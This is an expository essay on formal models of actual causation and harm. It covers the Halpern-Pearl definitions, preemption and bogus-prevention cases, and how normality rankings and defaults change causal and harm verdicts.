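# Normality and Default Settings in Formal Accounts of Causation and Harm

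## Causal models, actual causes and harm: what a verdict is made of

Formal accounts of causation and harm try to state mathematically when one particular event caused another and when it harmed somebody. Many also need a default, an assumption about what is normal or what a person could expect, to compare with what actually happened. A customer who leaves without tipping seems to harm the waiter in the United States, where waiters depend heavily on tips for income, but not in much of Europe, where nobody expects a tip. The causal facts are the same in both places, since in each the waiter would have been better off if the customer had tipped.

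Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use the tip to argue that causal facts alone do not settle whether someone suffered harm. They wanted a definition precise enough for autonomous systems, which have no informal understanding of harm. Their definition builds on earlier work on actual causation, the relation between a particular event and a particular outcome it brought about (these faulty brakes caused this accident). Scientists mostly study general tendencies instead, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Actual causation interests lawyers and moral philosophers because it bears on responsibility, and it has proved very hard to define.

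### Variables, equations and interventions

The most influential recent definitions start from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables together with equations for how each depends on the others. The stock example is a forest fire. Let L be 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not, let M be 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and let FF be 1 if the forest burns. If either source of fire is enough, the equation is

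FF = max(L, M).

If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, the equation is FF = min(L, M) instead. The equals sign assigns the value on the right to the variable on the left, as in a computer program. FF takes the larger (or smaller) of the values of L and M, but a fire that starts in some other way does not make lightning strike.

L and M get their values from variables whose own values come from outside the model. These outside variables cover everything the modeller does not want to examine, such as the weather and the arsonist's state of mind. A setting of them is called a context. In the context (1, 1), lightning strikes and the arsonist drops the match, and the equations then determine the values of the other variables. This works as long as no variable influences itself through a loop, which the definitions below assume.

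An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding that variable's equation. To find out what would have happened had the arsonist kept the match, we replace the equation for M with M = 0, keep the other equations and solve again. The forest still burns under the max equation, because of the lightning, but not under the min equation. Halpern and Hitchcock (2015), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, think of an intervention as some independent process that takes over from a variable's usual causes, so it need not be a person's action.

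A causal model contains causal information, but of a different kind from the actual causation it is used to define, so the definition is not circular. The equation FF = max(L, M) is true even of a forest that never burns, because it gives the results of possible interventions and leaves open what actually happened, which actual causation depends on. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, Halpern and Hitchcock (2010) note that once a modeller has chosen the variables, the world determines which equations are correct, and experiments can in principle check them. The world does not settle the choice of variables in this way, and that choice can change the causal verdict. For the same reason, McDonald's *Causal Models and Metaphysics* separates the "recipe" for reading causes off a model from the question of which models are apt, and a verdict needs both a recipe and an apt model.

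### Two failures of the but-for test

The simplest method is the but-for test, perhaps the most widely used test of causation in tort law. Under this test, an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred without the act. In a model, this means setting the candidate cause to a different value and checking whether the outcome changes.

If a forest fire needs both lightning and a match, each passes the but-for test, because the forest would not have burned without it. If either is enough and both occur, neither passes, because the other would still have burned the forest. In this second kind of case, which philosophers call overdetermination, the fire has no cause under the test.

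A second kind of failure comes from a story by the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock. An assassin poisons a drink, and the victim drinks it and dies. Had the assassin not done so, a backup would have. Halpern and Hitchcock model the story with four variables: A for the assassin poisoning the drink, R for the backup being ready, B for the backup poisoning the drink, and D for the victim's death. The context fixes A and R, and the other two equations are

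B = (1 − A) × R

D = max(A, B).

The backup acts only if she is ready and the assassin has not acted. In the actual context A = 1 and R = 1, so B = 0 and D = 1. Setting A to 0 makes the backup act, so B = 1 and the victim still dies. The assassin's act therefore fails the but-for test, although the victim died of the assassin's poison.

This is a case of preemption, in which one potential cause cuts off another. Unlike in the fire example, only one of the two processes ever ran. A repaired but-for test has to count the assassin as a cause without also counting the backup, who did nothing.

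### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, kept the but-for question but changed the situation in which we ask it. On their approach, an event caused an outcome if the outcome depends on it under certain suppositions about other events. For instance, the victim's death depends on the assassin if we suppose that the backup does not poison the drink. It is hard to say which suppositions to allow. If we could suppose anything, we could suppose that the assassin stayed at home, and then the death would depend on the backup's readiness.

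Halpern and Pearl published one answer in 2001 and a revised one in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) gives the simplest version, in which facts may be held fixed only as they actually were. When people explain why the assassin and not the backup killed the victim, they point to an actual fact, that the backup put nothing in the drink. Let X = x be the candidate cause, which may be one event or several together, and let φ be the outcome. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ, in a given model and context, if three conditions hold.

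- AC1. X = x and φ both actually happened.
- AC2. There is another value x′ for X, and a set W of other variables, such that φ does not happen when one sets X to x′ and holds every variable in W at its actual value.
- AC3. X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused the fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also have caused it. When W is empty, AC2 is the but-for test. The witness is the alternative situation used to satisfy AC2, in which the outcome does not occur.

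In the poisoning example, the candidate cause is A = 1 and the outcome is D = 1. Both happened, so AC1 holds. AC3 holds because a single event has no smaller part. For AC2, we can choose W to contain only B, whose actual value was 0. If A is set to 0 while B is held at 0, then D = max(0, 0) = 0 and the victim lives, so the assassin's act is a cause.

The backup's readiness, R = 1, is not a cause. If R is set to 0, the victim still dies because A is still 1, and holding other variables at their actual values cannot change that. The readiness is also not part of a joint cause with the assassin's act, because that act satisfies AC2 on its own and AC3 therefore rejects the pair.

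The witness is peculiar because the backup does nothing in it, contrary to her own equation, even though she is ready and nobody has poisoned the drink. AC1 to AC3 don't count this against the witness, but a ranking of situations by normality might.

The result also depends on B having its own variable. Substituting the equation for B into the equation for D gives D = max(A, R). In this shorter model the victim dies under exactly the same settings of A and R, but the model has the same form as the forest fire, and the assassin's act is no longer a cause by itself. Halpern and Hitchcock, in their modelling paper, conclude that in general a model of preemption needs some variable whose value depends on which candidate caused the outcome. Lawyers apply the same rule when they argue about whose shot was fatal and present evidence of the side from which the bullet entered.

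The modified definition gives a less comfortable verdict on the fire itself. When either the lightning or the match would have been enough, neither L = 1 nor M = 1 is a cause, because the forest still burns if the lightning is removed and the match keeps its actual value. Only the two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". Halpern thinks this is arguably an advantage, since the definition then separates a fire that needed both sources from a fire that needed only one. He also shows that a richer model changes the verdict. It adds three variables, for a fire from lightning alone, a fire from the match alone, and a fire from both. In the actual context only the last is 1. If the other two are held at 0 and the lightning is removed, there is no fire, so the lightning becomes a cause in its own right. He defends this by arguing that anyone who puts the mechanism into the model evidently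 cares how the fire came about.

*Actual Causality* (Halpern 2016) sets out all three versions of the definition and recommends the modified one. Rosenberg and Glymour (2018) replied that simple cases of overdetermination remain a problem for the book's theory, and that its conditions on normality do not clearly fix this. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that a definition of actual causation is the right one, and thinks the best one can do is show that it is useful.

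### The 2005 version

The normality ordering, which ranks possible situations by how normal they are, was first added to the 2005 definition. That definition differs from the modified one only in AC2. The 2005 version of AC2 allows the variables in W to be set to values they did not actually have. In the forest fire example, one may suppose that the arsonist did not drop the match. The forest then burns if and only if lightning strikes, so the lightning is a cause. By the same reasoning, so is the match.

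This freedom would make the backup poisoner's readiness a cause of the death, but a further clause, AC2(b), rules it out by requiring the candidate cause to be sufficient for the outcome. With X at its actual value, φ must still hold under any subset of the supposed changes to W, whichever of the remaining variables are also reset to their actual values. The death depends on the backup's readiness only if one supposes that the assassin did nothing. If one then resets B to its actual value of 0, the victim lives even though the backup is ready, so AC2(b) is not met and her readiness is not a cause.

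The 2005 revision added the words "or any selection of them" in response to a counterexample by Mark Hopkins and Pearl. One man loads a second man's gun, the second man does not shoot, and a third loads his own gun and kills a prisoner. Under the 2001 wording, loading the unfired gun was a cause of the death, because one could suppose that the second man shot and the third did not, in which case the death would depend on the loading. Under the 2005 wording, one must also check the case in which only the third man's behaviour changes. The prisoner survives in that case, so loading the unfired gun is not a cause.

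Even after that revision, supposing things that never happened caused problems. If candidate A beats candidate B by 17 votes to 2, the 2005 definition counts A's voters, but not B's, as causes of the victory. If a third candidate, C, runs and gets no votes, B's two voters also become causes of A's victory. This is because, if eight of A's voters had switched to C, A would lead C by nine to eight, and moving one vote from B to C would produce a tie. The modified definition rules out this reasoning because those eight votes for C were never cast.

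Other spurious causes came from cases whose equations match those of the forest fire, so the equations alone could not distinguish them. In response, *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) added a normality ordering to the 2005 definition. Halpern and Hitchcock later allowed the ordering to leave some situations unranked. Their central rule is that a witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened.

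Halpern (2015) proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is also a cause under the 2001 and 2005 definitions. The modified definition is therefore stricter and leaves fewer spurious causes for a normality ranking to remove. The 2005 definition, however, allows more witnesses. In the poisoner example, it allows one in which the backup was never ready (R = 0) and everybody behaves as the equations predict.

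### Harm as being worse off

Definitions of harm rely on the same formal tools. The most widely discussed is the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms a person if that person is worse off than they would otherwise have been. To put this in a model, Beckers and colleagues add a variable O for the outcome and give each outcome a utility, a number for how well off the person is. An event X = x that led to outcome o then harms the person if some alternative x′ would have led to an outcome o′ with a higher utility. The only causal test in this definition is the but-for test.

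Ben Bradley, who concluded that the notion of harm is "a Frankensteinian jumble", singled out two difficulties as very serious. One is preemption. Batman drops dead of a heart attack, and a millisecond later his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him had he still been alive. He would have died without the heart attack too, so on the comparative account the heart attack did him no harm, which is hard to believe.

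This case has the same structure as the poisoner case, with the heart attack as the assassin and the cannonball as the backup, and the same repair works. Beckers and colleagues include a variable for whether the cannonball kills Batman, and its actual value is 0. If that variable is held at 0 and the heart attack is removed, Batman lives. The heart attack therefore caused his death, and since he prefers being alive, it left him worse off. The problem was in the causal part of the account, and a better definition of causation removes it.

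The other difficulty is that the comparative account counts merely failing to benefit someone as harm. Batman thinks of giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, so on this account Batman harmed him. By the same reasoning, anyone who withholds a present harms the person who would have received it. Switching between versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition doesn't change this result, because Batman's decision is a but-for cause of Robin's going without the clubs, and Halpern proved in 2015 that a single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions.

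One might instead deny that omissions cause anything, as some philosophers do. Batman then does no harm, but neither does a neighbour who promised to water the plants and let them die, or the American customer who left no tip. People who see harm in those two cases but not in Batman's need a way to distinguish the omissions. Beckers and colleagues use a default utility, a level of well-being below which an outcome can count as harm. Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, but if he had been Batman's caddy for years and received a set every season, going without might well be a harm.

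### Where a default can enter

A verdict that someone caused harm therefore depends on four things that are not in the equations, and an assumption about what is normal or expected can enter through any of them.

- The variables and their values. Whatever a modeller leaves out, or treats as given from outside, cannot be a cause. Models of forest fires usually take oxygen for granted, though Halpern remarks in the 2008 paper that an analyst of fires on Mount Everest might not. The same goes for the range of values: if a variable for a company's conduct has only the values "did what it did" and "did nothing", no third course can enter the comparison.

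- The ranking of situations. Someone who always leaves work at 5:30 gets home late because of unusually bad traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also have got him home on time, but few people would call the 5:30 departure the cause. A ranking can bear on harm as well. If one ranks a gift of golf clubs as less normal than no gift, the witness against Batman drops out, and with it the claim that he caused Robin's loss.

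- The contrast. This is the specific alternative in a claim that one thing rather than another was the cause. A doctor who gives half the usual dose does worse by the patient than the full dose would have done and better than no dose at all. Beckers and colleagues write the contrast into their definition of causation, for the act and for the outcome. The comparative account asks only for some better alternative, so the more options a model includes, the more acts count as harmful.

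- The default utility. For the waiter it is either the evening's income with the tip or the income without it, and the equations are the same whichever one chooses. Jonathan Richens and two co-authors, in a rival account, fix the baseline with a default action instead, so that what matters is what the agent would ordinarily have done.

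## Deciding whether a case needs a default at all

Adding one variable to the model, with no assumption about what is normal, made Batman's heart attack a cause of his death. But no added variable would remove the verdict that he harmed Robin by keeping the golf clubs. The clearest way to learn which kind of case one has is to look at stories in which the equations are correct but the verdict still seems wrong.

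### One set of equations, two verdicts

The best-known example comes from Hitchcock's *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason* (2007), which adapts a case by Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to use it. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the intended victim's coffee that would have neutralised the poison. The intended victim drinks the coffee and survives. Philosophers call this bogus prevention, and most people would say that the antidote did not cause the survival.

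Let A be 1 if the assassin poisons the coffee, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is antidote, so

VS = max(1 − A, B).

In the actual context A = 0 and B = 1, so VS = max(1 − A, B) = max(1, 1) = 1. If we treat "no poison" as its own variable, equal to 1 − A, the equation takes the maximum of two variables that are both 1. The case then has the same structure as the forest fire in which lightning and a match both occur and either is enough, with "no poison" in place of the lightning, the antidote in place of the match, and survival in place of the fire.

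A definition that uses only the equations and the actual values must therefore treat the antidote the same way as the match. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism, after the mathematical term for sameness of structure. The 2005 definition, which counts the match as a cause, allows us to suppose that the assassin did use the poison. Under that supposition, the victim lives with the antidote and dies without it, so the definition also counts the antidote as a cause of his survival.

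The modified definition does not allow that supposition, because there was no poison. When A = 0, the victim lives whatever the bodyguard does, so the antidote alone is not a cause. But the pair A = 0 and B = 1 is a cause. Changing both gives VS = max(0, 0) = 0, and neither event satisfies AC2 alone, so the pair is minimal. The antidote is thus part of a cause, as the match was. Halpern could defend that description of the match, which burned part of the forest, but it is an odd description of the antidote, which had no poison to counteract.

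Hitchcock's other story has two bodyguards who want to look as if they have foiled a poisoning. One puts antidote in the victim's drink. His partner waits until the antidote is safely in and then adds poison. If something had stopped the antidote, the partner would not have added the poison. The victim drinks the harmless mixture and lives. With B for the antidote and P for the poison, the equations are

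P = B

VS = max(1 − P, B).

The antidote fails the but-for test, because without it there would have been no poison and the victim would have lived. But the poison was actually given (P = 1), and holding P at 1 while setting B to 0 gives VS = max(0, 0) = 0, so the victim dies. The antidote therefore satisfies AC2 by itself and is a full cause of the survival even under the modified definition.

The same reasoning showed earlier that the assassin, not his backup, killed the victim. If we take the backup's readiness as given, the two stories have the same form, with the antidote corresponding to the assassin's poison and the absence of poison to the backup's poison. Halpern and Hitchcock report that most people, "although by no means all", deny that the antidote caused the survival, since it brought about the threat it then removed.

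Omissions raise a separate difficulty. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and the flowers die. Their death depends on the weather and on the neighbour in the same way. Some philosophers, including Helen Beebee and Michael Moore, hold that the weather was a cause and the neighbour's negligence was not, while others count both as causes. Both sides agree about what would have happened if the neighbour had watered the flowers, so they are not disagreeing about the equations. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of disagreement, and a theory that gives one verdict per model cannot match every view.

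### Adding defaults

Hitchcock (2007), Ned Hall (2007) and Halpern (2008) responded by adding information that the equations lack. Their approaches differ, but all distinguish default states from deviant ones. People take a default state to hold unless there is reason to think otherwise, and a deviant state or event is a departure from it. Gallow (2023) still builds his rules on this distinction in *How to trace a causal process*.

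The distinction between defaults and departures from them separates the fire case from the coffee case. Lightning and a dropped match are both departures from the default. The absence of poison is a default, so the two variables in the coffee equation no longer have the same status. Hall wanted to separate measures that stop a real threat from safeguards against a threat that never comes. A neighbourhood patrol that turns away a burglar causes a family to sleep peacefully. On a night when no burglar comes, the patrol does not cause their peaceful sleep, although it would have if one had come. Hall argues that an analysis using only equations will count the patrol as a cause on both nights.

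The two bodyguards case also differs from the two assassins case, because only the assassins' victim faces a threat that does not depend on the candidate cause. If the assassin does not poison the drink, the backup does, and the victim dies. If the bodyguard leaves the antidote out of the drink, the partner adds no poison and the victim lives, so everything is in its default state.

Halpern's rule requires a witness to be at least as normal as what happened, so the result depends on the ranking. Nappo (2016), in *Causal Models and Default*, illustrates the rule with a ranking based on the number of substances added to the drink, fewer being more normal. On that ranking the antidote still counts as a cause, although Nappo reports the opposite. The witness, a drink with only poison in it, is as normal as the actual drink, which has only antidote in it. For the antidote not to count as a cause,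 the ranking has to make poisoning a man less normal than protecting him.

Halpern and Hitchcock count it as an advantage that people can accept the same equations but rank the normality of situations differently, because this explains why they disagree about omissions. Someone who expects neighbours to water each other's flowers will count a neighbour's failure to water them as a cause.

McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, sees the same flexibility as a drawback. Moral rules, social conventions and statistical frequencies can conflict, and a complete account would have to specify which of them count and how to weigh them. If social rules do count, then what caused what depends partly on rules like who may borrow pens from a department office. Defenders of defaults can answer this second point by saying that the equations remain as objective as before, and only the judgment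 that a particular event was an actual cause becomes relative to norms.

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017), in *Cause without Default*, object that defaults belong to psychology. In a 2015 draft that Nappo quotes, they accept that people's views about what is normal affect their causal judgments, but they attribute this to a general cognitive bias. Similar effects appear in judgments of probability, and nobody would add defaults to the probability calculus to match them. Nappo doubts that it is only a bias. A fire depends on both oxygen and a match, and he thinks knowing what is normal helps people pick out the factor worth blaming or changing.

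Blanchard and Schaffer also complain that a default comes close to "a free parameter", and a case from Nappo supports them. An automatic switch sends a train over a mountain line or a sea line with equal probability. An obstacle blocks the sea line, the switch happens to point to the mountains, and the train arrives. The position of the switch was surely a cause of the arrival. But neither position is more frequent, and no rule favours either. If one ranks arriving as more normal than not arriving, the witness, in which the train takes the sea line and gets stuck, is less normal than what happened, and the switch no longer counts as a cause. To avoid this result, one has to rank the two situations as equally normal, and the only reason to do so is that one already knows the switch was a cause.

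In his other railway case, engineers use a security system to clear a blocked line just in time. If they activate it every day as a precaution, even when they think the line is clear, then activating it is entirely normal, but it still prevented an accident on the day of the blockage. In both railway cases the event passes the but-for test and everybody accepts the verdict, so adding a default can only introduce an error.

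### Adding the missing variable

The alternative is to say that the model of the coffee leaves something out, namely whether any poison was neutralised. Let N be 1 if it was. The equations become

N = min(A, B)

VS = max(1 − A, N).

In the actual context, A = 0 and B = 1, so N = 0 and VS = 1. With no poison in the coffee, removing the antidote changes nothing, even if N is held at its actual value, so the antidote is still not a cause by itself. It is also no longer part of a cause. If A is set to 1 and N is held at its actual value of 0, then VS = max(0, 0) = 0, so the absence of poison is a cause by itself. Any cause that included the antidote would also have to include the absence of poison, because without poison the victim lives whatever else one changes. AC3 rules out such a cause because it is not minimal.

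The antidote is also not a cause of the victim's survival under the 2005 definition. His survival depends on the antidote only if we suppose there was poison. AC2(b) then requires that he still live when N is reset to 0, but he dies.

The repaired model has the same form as the earlier case of the assassin and his backup. The absence of poison corresponds to the assassin's act, and the antidote corresponds to the backup's readiness, which was never needed and was not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves noted that the richer model gives the right verdict. Blanchard and Schaffer generalized this into the condition that a suitable model must include enough events to capture the "essential structure" of the situation.

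McDonald agrees with the remedy but objects that nobody has said which structure is essential. If causal intuition has to decide, the condition explains nothing. Her replacement, Evident Mediation, concerns variables that lie between two others. If Suzy throws a rock and a window shatters, one can add a variable for the rock hitting the window, and the equation for the window then no longer needs to include the throw. Such a variable fully mediates between throw and window, and a modeller may leave it out. N only partially mediates between the poison and survival. The equation for survival must include both N and the poison, because without any poison the victim lives even though nothing is neutralised. Evident Mediation requires a model to include every event of this kind.

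McDonald's reason for the principle is that the definitions can hold an event fixed only if it has a variable. The principle also explains a repair that modellers were already making. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a window. Suzy's arrives first, and Billy's flies through the space where the window used to be. A model with variables only for the two throws and the window has the same form as the forest fire model and treats the throws alike. The standard solution adds a variable for Billy's rock hitting the window. That variable partially mediates, so McDonald's principle requires it regardless of who one thinks broke the window.

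One of Nappo's counterexamples to defaults also supports adding the extra variable. Suzy throws a ball to Billy. Engineers have raised a transparent partition between them that would stop the ball, but Billy's dog leaps up and catches it first. The partition does not seem to have kept the ball from Billy. A model whose only variables are the partition, the dog's catch and whether Billy gets the ball has the same form as the forest fire model. Defaults do not help here, because a partition in a field and a spectacular catch are both unusual. The witness with neither is therefore more normal than what happened, and the partition counts as a cause under the 2005 definition.

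Nappo then adds variables for the ball being in the dog's mouth and for the ball hitting the partition, and reports that the verdict stays the same. But Nappo overlooks part of AC2(b). The ball did not actually hit the partition, and AC2(b) requires that Billy still not get the ball when we reset that variable to its actual value. If the dog doesn't catch the ball and the ball doesn't hit the partition, it reaches Billy. The partition is therefore not a cause in the richer model, where it plays the same role as the unused antidote.

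McDonald argues that the principle adds variables one at a time and judges each against those already in the model, so it does not demand endless variables. For example, striking a cue ball sends the eight ball into a pocket only if nothing blocks it, and many things could. If the model has no variable for a possible obstacle, striking the ball makes no difference to whether a block occurs, so a variable for blocking would not mediate between the strike and the eight ball's going in. Once the model includes the obstacle, the principle requires the variable for blocking too.

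She has a less satisfying answer to how anyone knows that nothing is missing. She says one should look for an obvious omission and check whether the model reproduces ordinary causal judgments. She concedes that this is not ideal, since a person who dislikes a verdict can always say that the model must lack a variable, but she replies that the person then has to name it. This is a real constraint in the coffee case, because a chemist could establish whether any poison was neutralised without a view about what is normal.

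### What extra variables cannot do

The antidote remains a cause when N is added to the story of the two bodyguards. The equations become P = B, N = min(B, P) and VS = max(1 − P, N), and every variable has the actual value 1. If we hold P at 1 and set B to 0, then N is 0 and the victim dies.

Blanchard and Schaffer point out that the story no longer has the same form as that of the two assassins, so a better definition might at least treat the two stories differently. They also suggest that the verdict sounds wrong because the antidote led to the poisoning and would have caused the victim's death if it had failed to neutralise the poison.

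McDonald thinks there may be no problem left to solve. Enough antidote of the right kind did stop the poison, and people may resist saying so because calling someone's act the cause of a rescue normally implies praise. The bodyguard deserves none, since his act also produced the danger. She admits that anyone still convinced that the antidote was not a cause has a reason to prefer an account with defaults. People's judgments about the case can't settle this, because what those judgments mean is itself in dispute.

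Omissions pose a more general obstacle. An accurate model must agree with the facts about what would have happened. If the flowers would have lived had the neighbour watered them, every accurate model with a variable for her watering contains that dependence. Since passing the but-for test is enough to make a single event a cause, adding variables cannot stop her failure to water the flowers from counting as one. McDonald says that her principle is not meant to deal with omissions, and Blanchard and Schaffer handle them with a separate condition on models.

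A modeller can remove a variable instead of assigning it a default, but Nappo shows that this brings the default back. A gardener fails to water the plants and they die. The Queen did not water them either, and they would have lived if she had. In a model that includes both people, the plants die only if neither waters them, so the Queen is as much a cause as the gardener. This model has the same form as the wet forest that needs two sources of fire. The modeller can rank the Queen's watering as abnormal or leave her out, but the reason for either choice is that nobody expects her to water the plants. Leaving her out avoids the ranking but still relies on the default, which the model no longer shows.

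The values of a variable can hide a default in the same way. Like other authors, McDonald requires a variable's values to cover every way the event could have gone. A variable for whether Suzy throws a rock meets this condition only if she could not have thrown a brick. Somebody has to decide what could have happened, and that decision can affect whether an act counts as harm. If the variable for a doctor's dose has only the values "half" and "none", a doctor who gave half can only have helped her patient, whereas if it has only "half" and "full", she can only have made things worse.

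Nappo concludes that choosing the variables and breaking the isomorphism are a single problem, and that neither remedy gives a complete theory. He is right that defaults can enter through the choice of variables, but it doesn't follow that they always do. Someone who adds N because it records whether any poison was neutralised relies on chemistry, while someone who leaves the Queen out of the model relies on an expectation about what queens do.

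### A test for whether a default is necessary

These results suggest a procedure for a case in which a definition names a cause, or part of one.

1. Apply the but-for test to the event. If the outcome depends on it and the verdict seems right, as with the railway switch, leave the model alone. If the outcome depends on it and the verdict seems wrong, no extra variable will help, and a default is necessary.

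2. If the event fails the but-for test, look for a missing event that shows whether it did its work, such as a neutralisation or an impact. Add a variable for it, keep the meaning of the other variables the same and apply the definition again. If the wrong verdict disappears, the better model was enough, provided that evidence could in principle settle the value of the new variable.

3. If the verdict survives, ask whether the doubt concerns the cause or the credit. Someone who agrees that the antidote stopped the poison, and only denies that the bodyguard deserves thanks, can accept the causal verdict without a default. Someone who still denies the causal claim needs a default or a different definition.

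4. Whatever the result, put back any variable or value that the modeller left out, and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, ask for the reason. "It could not have happened" is a claim about the facts that evidence can support. "Nobody would expect it" is a default, and the modeller should state it openly.

For harm, one applies the first step to the loss, and neither Robin's case nor the waiter's goes past that step. Anyone who says that the waiter was harmed and Robin was not needs a default, and describing the restaurant or Batman's decision in more detail cannot replace it.

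## Ranking situations by normality and reading off the causes

People rely on a default when they blame the neighbour, but not the Queen, for the dead flowers, and when they deny that the two bodyguards' antidote saved the victim. Halpern and Hitchcock turned Halpern's 2008 rule for such defaults into a full procedure for the 2005 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition. They add a normality ordering to the variables and equations of a causal model and call the result an extended causal model.

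The ordering compares situations. A situation gives a value to every variable in the model except the outside ones, and it need not obey the equations. The forest fire model has eight situations, one of which is a fire with neither lightning nor a match.

### The procedure

The notation s ⪰ s′ means that s is at least as normal as s′, s ≻ s′ means that s is strictly more normal, and s ≡ s′ means that they are equally normal. The procedure has four steps.

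1. Decide what is typical for each variable. If its value comes from outside the model, this is its default value, such as no lightning or no dropped match. A variable that depends on others in the model behaves typically when it obeys its equation, unless there is a specific reason to think otherwise.

2. Rank the situations. One situation is more normal than another if at least one variable is more typical in it and none is less typical. If some variables are more typical in one situation and some in the other, leave the pair unranked, unless there is a good reason to weigh one departure from the typical against another.

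3. Look for witnesses. An event is a cause if it satisfies the 2005 definition with a witness s such that s ⪰ the actual situation.

4. Grade the causes by their most normal witnesses. Halpern and Hitchcock expect people to call an event a cause more readily the more normal its best witness is, compared with the best witnesses for its rivals. What people call "the" cause is usually the event that comes out on top.

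The third step is based on an observation by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller. When people imagine that an event had not happened, they tend to change something exceptional in what led to it rather than something routine.

In the poisoned drink example, the assassin poisons the drink (A = 1), the backup is ready (R = 1) but does nothing (B = 0), and the victim dies (D = 1). Assassins and their backups are unusual, so A and R are typically 0. B and D behave typically if B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B). The 2005 definition allows a witness with neither an assassin nor a backup, in which all four variables are 0. This witness is strictly more normal than the actual situation, because A and R are more typical in it and B and D behave typically in both. The assassin's act is therefore a cause.

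The modified definition of 2015 does worse with this ranking. It can hold variables only at their actual values, so its witness has A = 0, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 0, and the backup does nothing although her equation requires her to act. A's value is more typical than in the actual situation and B's is less typical, so the ranking does not order the two situations and the assassin no longer counts as a cause. The assassin counts as a cause again if the backup's inaction is treated as typical whatever the assassin does. Halpern and Hitchcock do this in a shorter model without R, and they admit that it is an exception to their first step.

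That step also settles the case of the two bodyguards, in which the partner adds poison only after the antidote is in (P = B). In the witness, there is poison but no antidote, and the victim dies. Because P depends on B, the ranking must consider how typical the partner's response to B is. Adding poison regardless of the antidote is murder, which is less typical than the fraud of adding it only when it is harmless. The witness is therefore less typical in the partner's behavior but more typical in lacking the unusual antidote, so it cannot be ranked against the actual situation, and the antidote is not a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock call it a subtle mistake to look only at the value of P, which is 1 in both situations. That would make the witness more normal and the antidote a cause.

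### Why some situations stay unranked

In his 2008 paper Halpern gave every situation a rank, a whole number (or infinity) that is higher for less normal situations. A witness counted if its rank was no higher than that of the actual situation. He had considered requiring a strictly lower rank but decided against it because of an election example. If A beats B by six votes to five and all voting patterns are equally normal, no witness has a lower rank than the actual result, so under the stricter rule none of A's voters would be a cause of the victory.

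Ranks work well when what is normal for one person depends on something else. Billy is ill in a hospital with 100 doctors, the hospital assigns doctor 1 to him, and nobody treats him. Halpern uses these ranks:

- Rank 0: no doctor is assigned and none treats him.
- Rank 1: one doctor is assigned and treats him.
- Rank 2: one doctor is assigned and nobody treats him.
- Rank 3: one doctor is assigned and a different one treats him.

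The actual situation has rank 2. The witness in which doctor 1 treats Billy has rank 1, so her omission is a cause of his still being ill the next day. The witness in which doctor 57 treats him has rank 3, so doctor 57's omission is not a cause. A fixed default value for "doctor 57 treats Billy" could not separate causes from non-causes in every case, because treating him would be normal for doctor 57 if the hospital had assigned her.

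A system of ranks compares every situation with every other, which causes trouble in the coffee case, where the assassin holds back his poison and the bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. Halpern, like Nappo after him, ranks the coffee by the number of substances in it. Coffee with only poison therefore ties with coffee with only antidote, and this tie keeps the bodyguard as a cause, although Halpern says otherwise. To exclude him, a total ranking has to put the poisoned coffee strictly below the coffee with antidote, and Halpern and Hitchcock find that order unnatural.

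Their own ordering may leave pairs of situations unranked. Unranked situations are not compared at all, so they don't count as equally normal. In the coffee case, the typical values are no poison and no antidote. The assassin's behaviour is more typical in the actual situation, and the bodyguard's is more typical in the witness, so the pair stays unranked. Because the witness is not ranked at least as normal as the actual situation, the bodyguard's antidote is not a cause.

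The assassin's decision to hold back the poison has the same witness, so it is not a cause of the survival either. Halpern and Hitchcock write that this "does not strike us as especially counterintuitive". But it leaves the model with no cause of the survival, and they say the other solution, adding a variable for whether any poison was neutralised, is arguably preferable.

Some of their readers objected that poisoning drinks is typical for an assassin. If so, both variables would be more typical in the witness, and the bodyguard would be a cause after all. Their reply is that the act is morally wrong, and unusual from the victim's point of view. The verdict therefore depends on whose point of view fixes the typical value, even though it doesn't require comparing the poison with the antidote.

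### One equation and four positions on the flowers

Let H be 1 if the weather is hot, W be 1 if the neighbour waters the flowers and D be 1 if they die. The equation is

D = H × (1 − W).

In the actual situation (H, W, D) = (1, 0, 1), since D = 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The flowers would have lived in cool weather, so the witness for the weather is (0, 0, 0). They would also have lived if the neighbour had watered them, so the witness for the neighbour's omission is (1, 1, 0). The weather and the omission both pass the but-for test, and without a ranking both are causes.

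Halpern and Hitchcock find four positions among philosophers. Beebee and Moore deny that omissions are ever causes, while David Lewis and Jonathan Schaffer hold that omissions like the neighbour's are genuine causes. Phil Dowe and Ned Hall give them a kind of secondary status. Sarah McGrath thinks the answer depends on whether the neighbour was supposed to water the flowers. Each position corresponds to a ranking of the same three situations.

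| Position | Ranking of (H, W, D) | Hot weather | Neighbour's omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions are never causes | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) ≻ (1, 1, 0) | Cause | Not a cause |
| Omissions are causes | (0, 0, 0) ≡ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Cause | Equally good cause |
| Omissions have secondary status | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Cause | Cause of a lower grade |
| It depends on duty: she had promised | (0, 0, 0) ≻ (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) ⪰ (1, 0, 1) | Cause | Cause |
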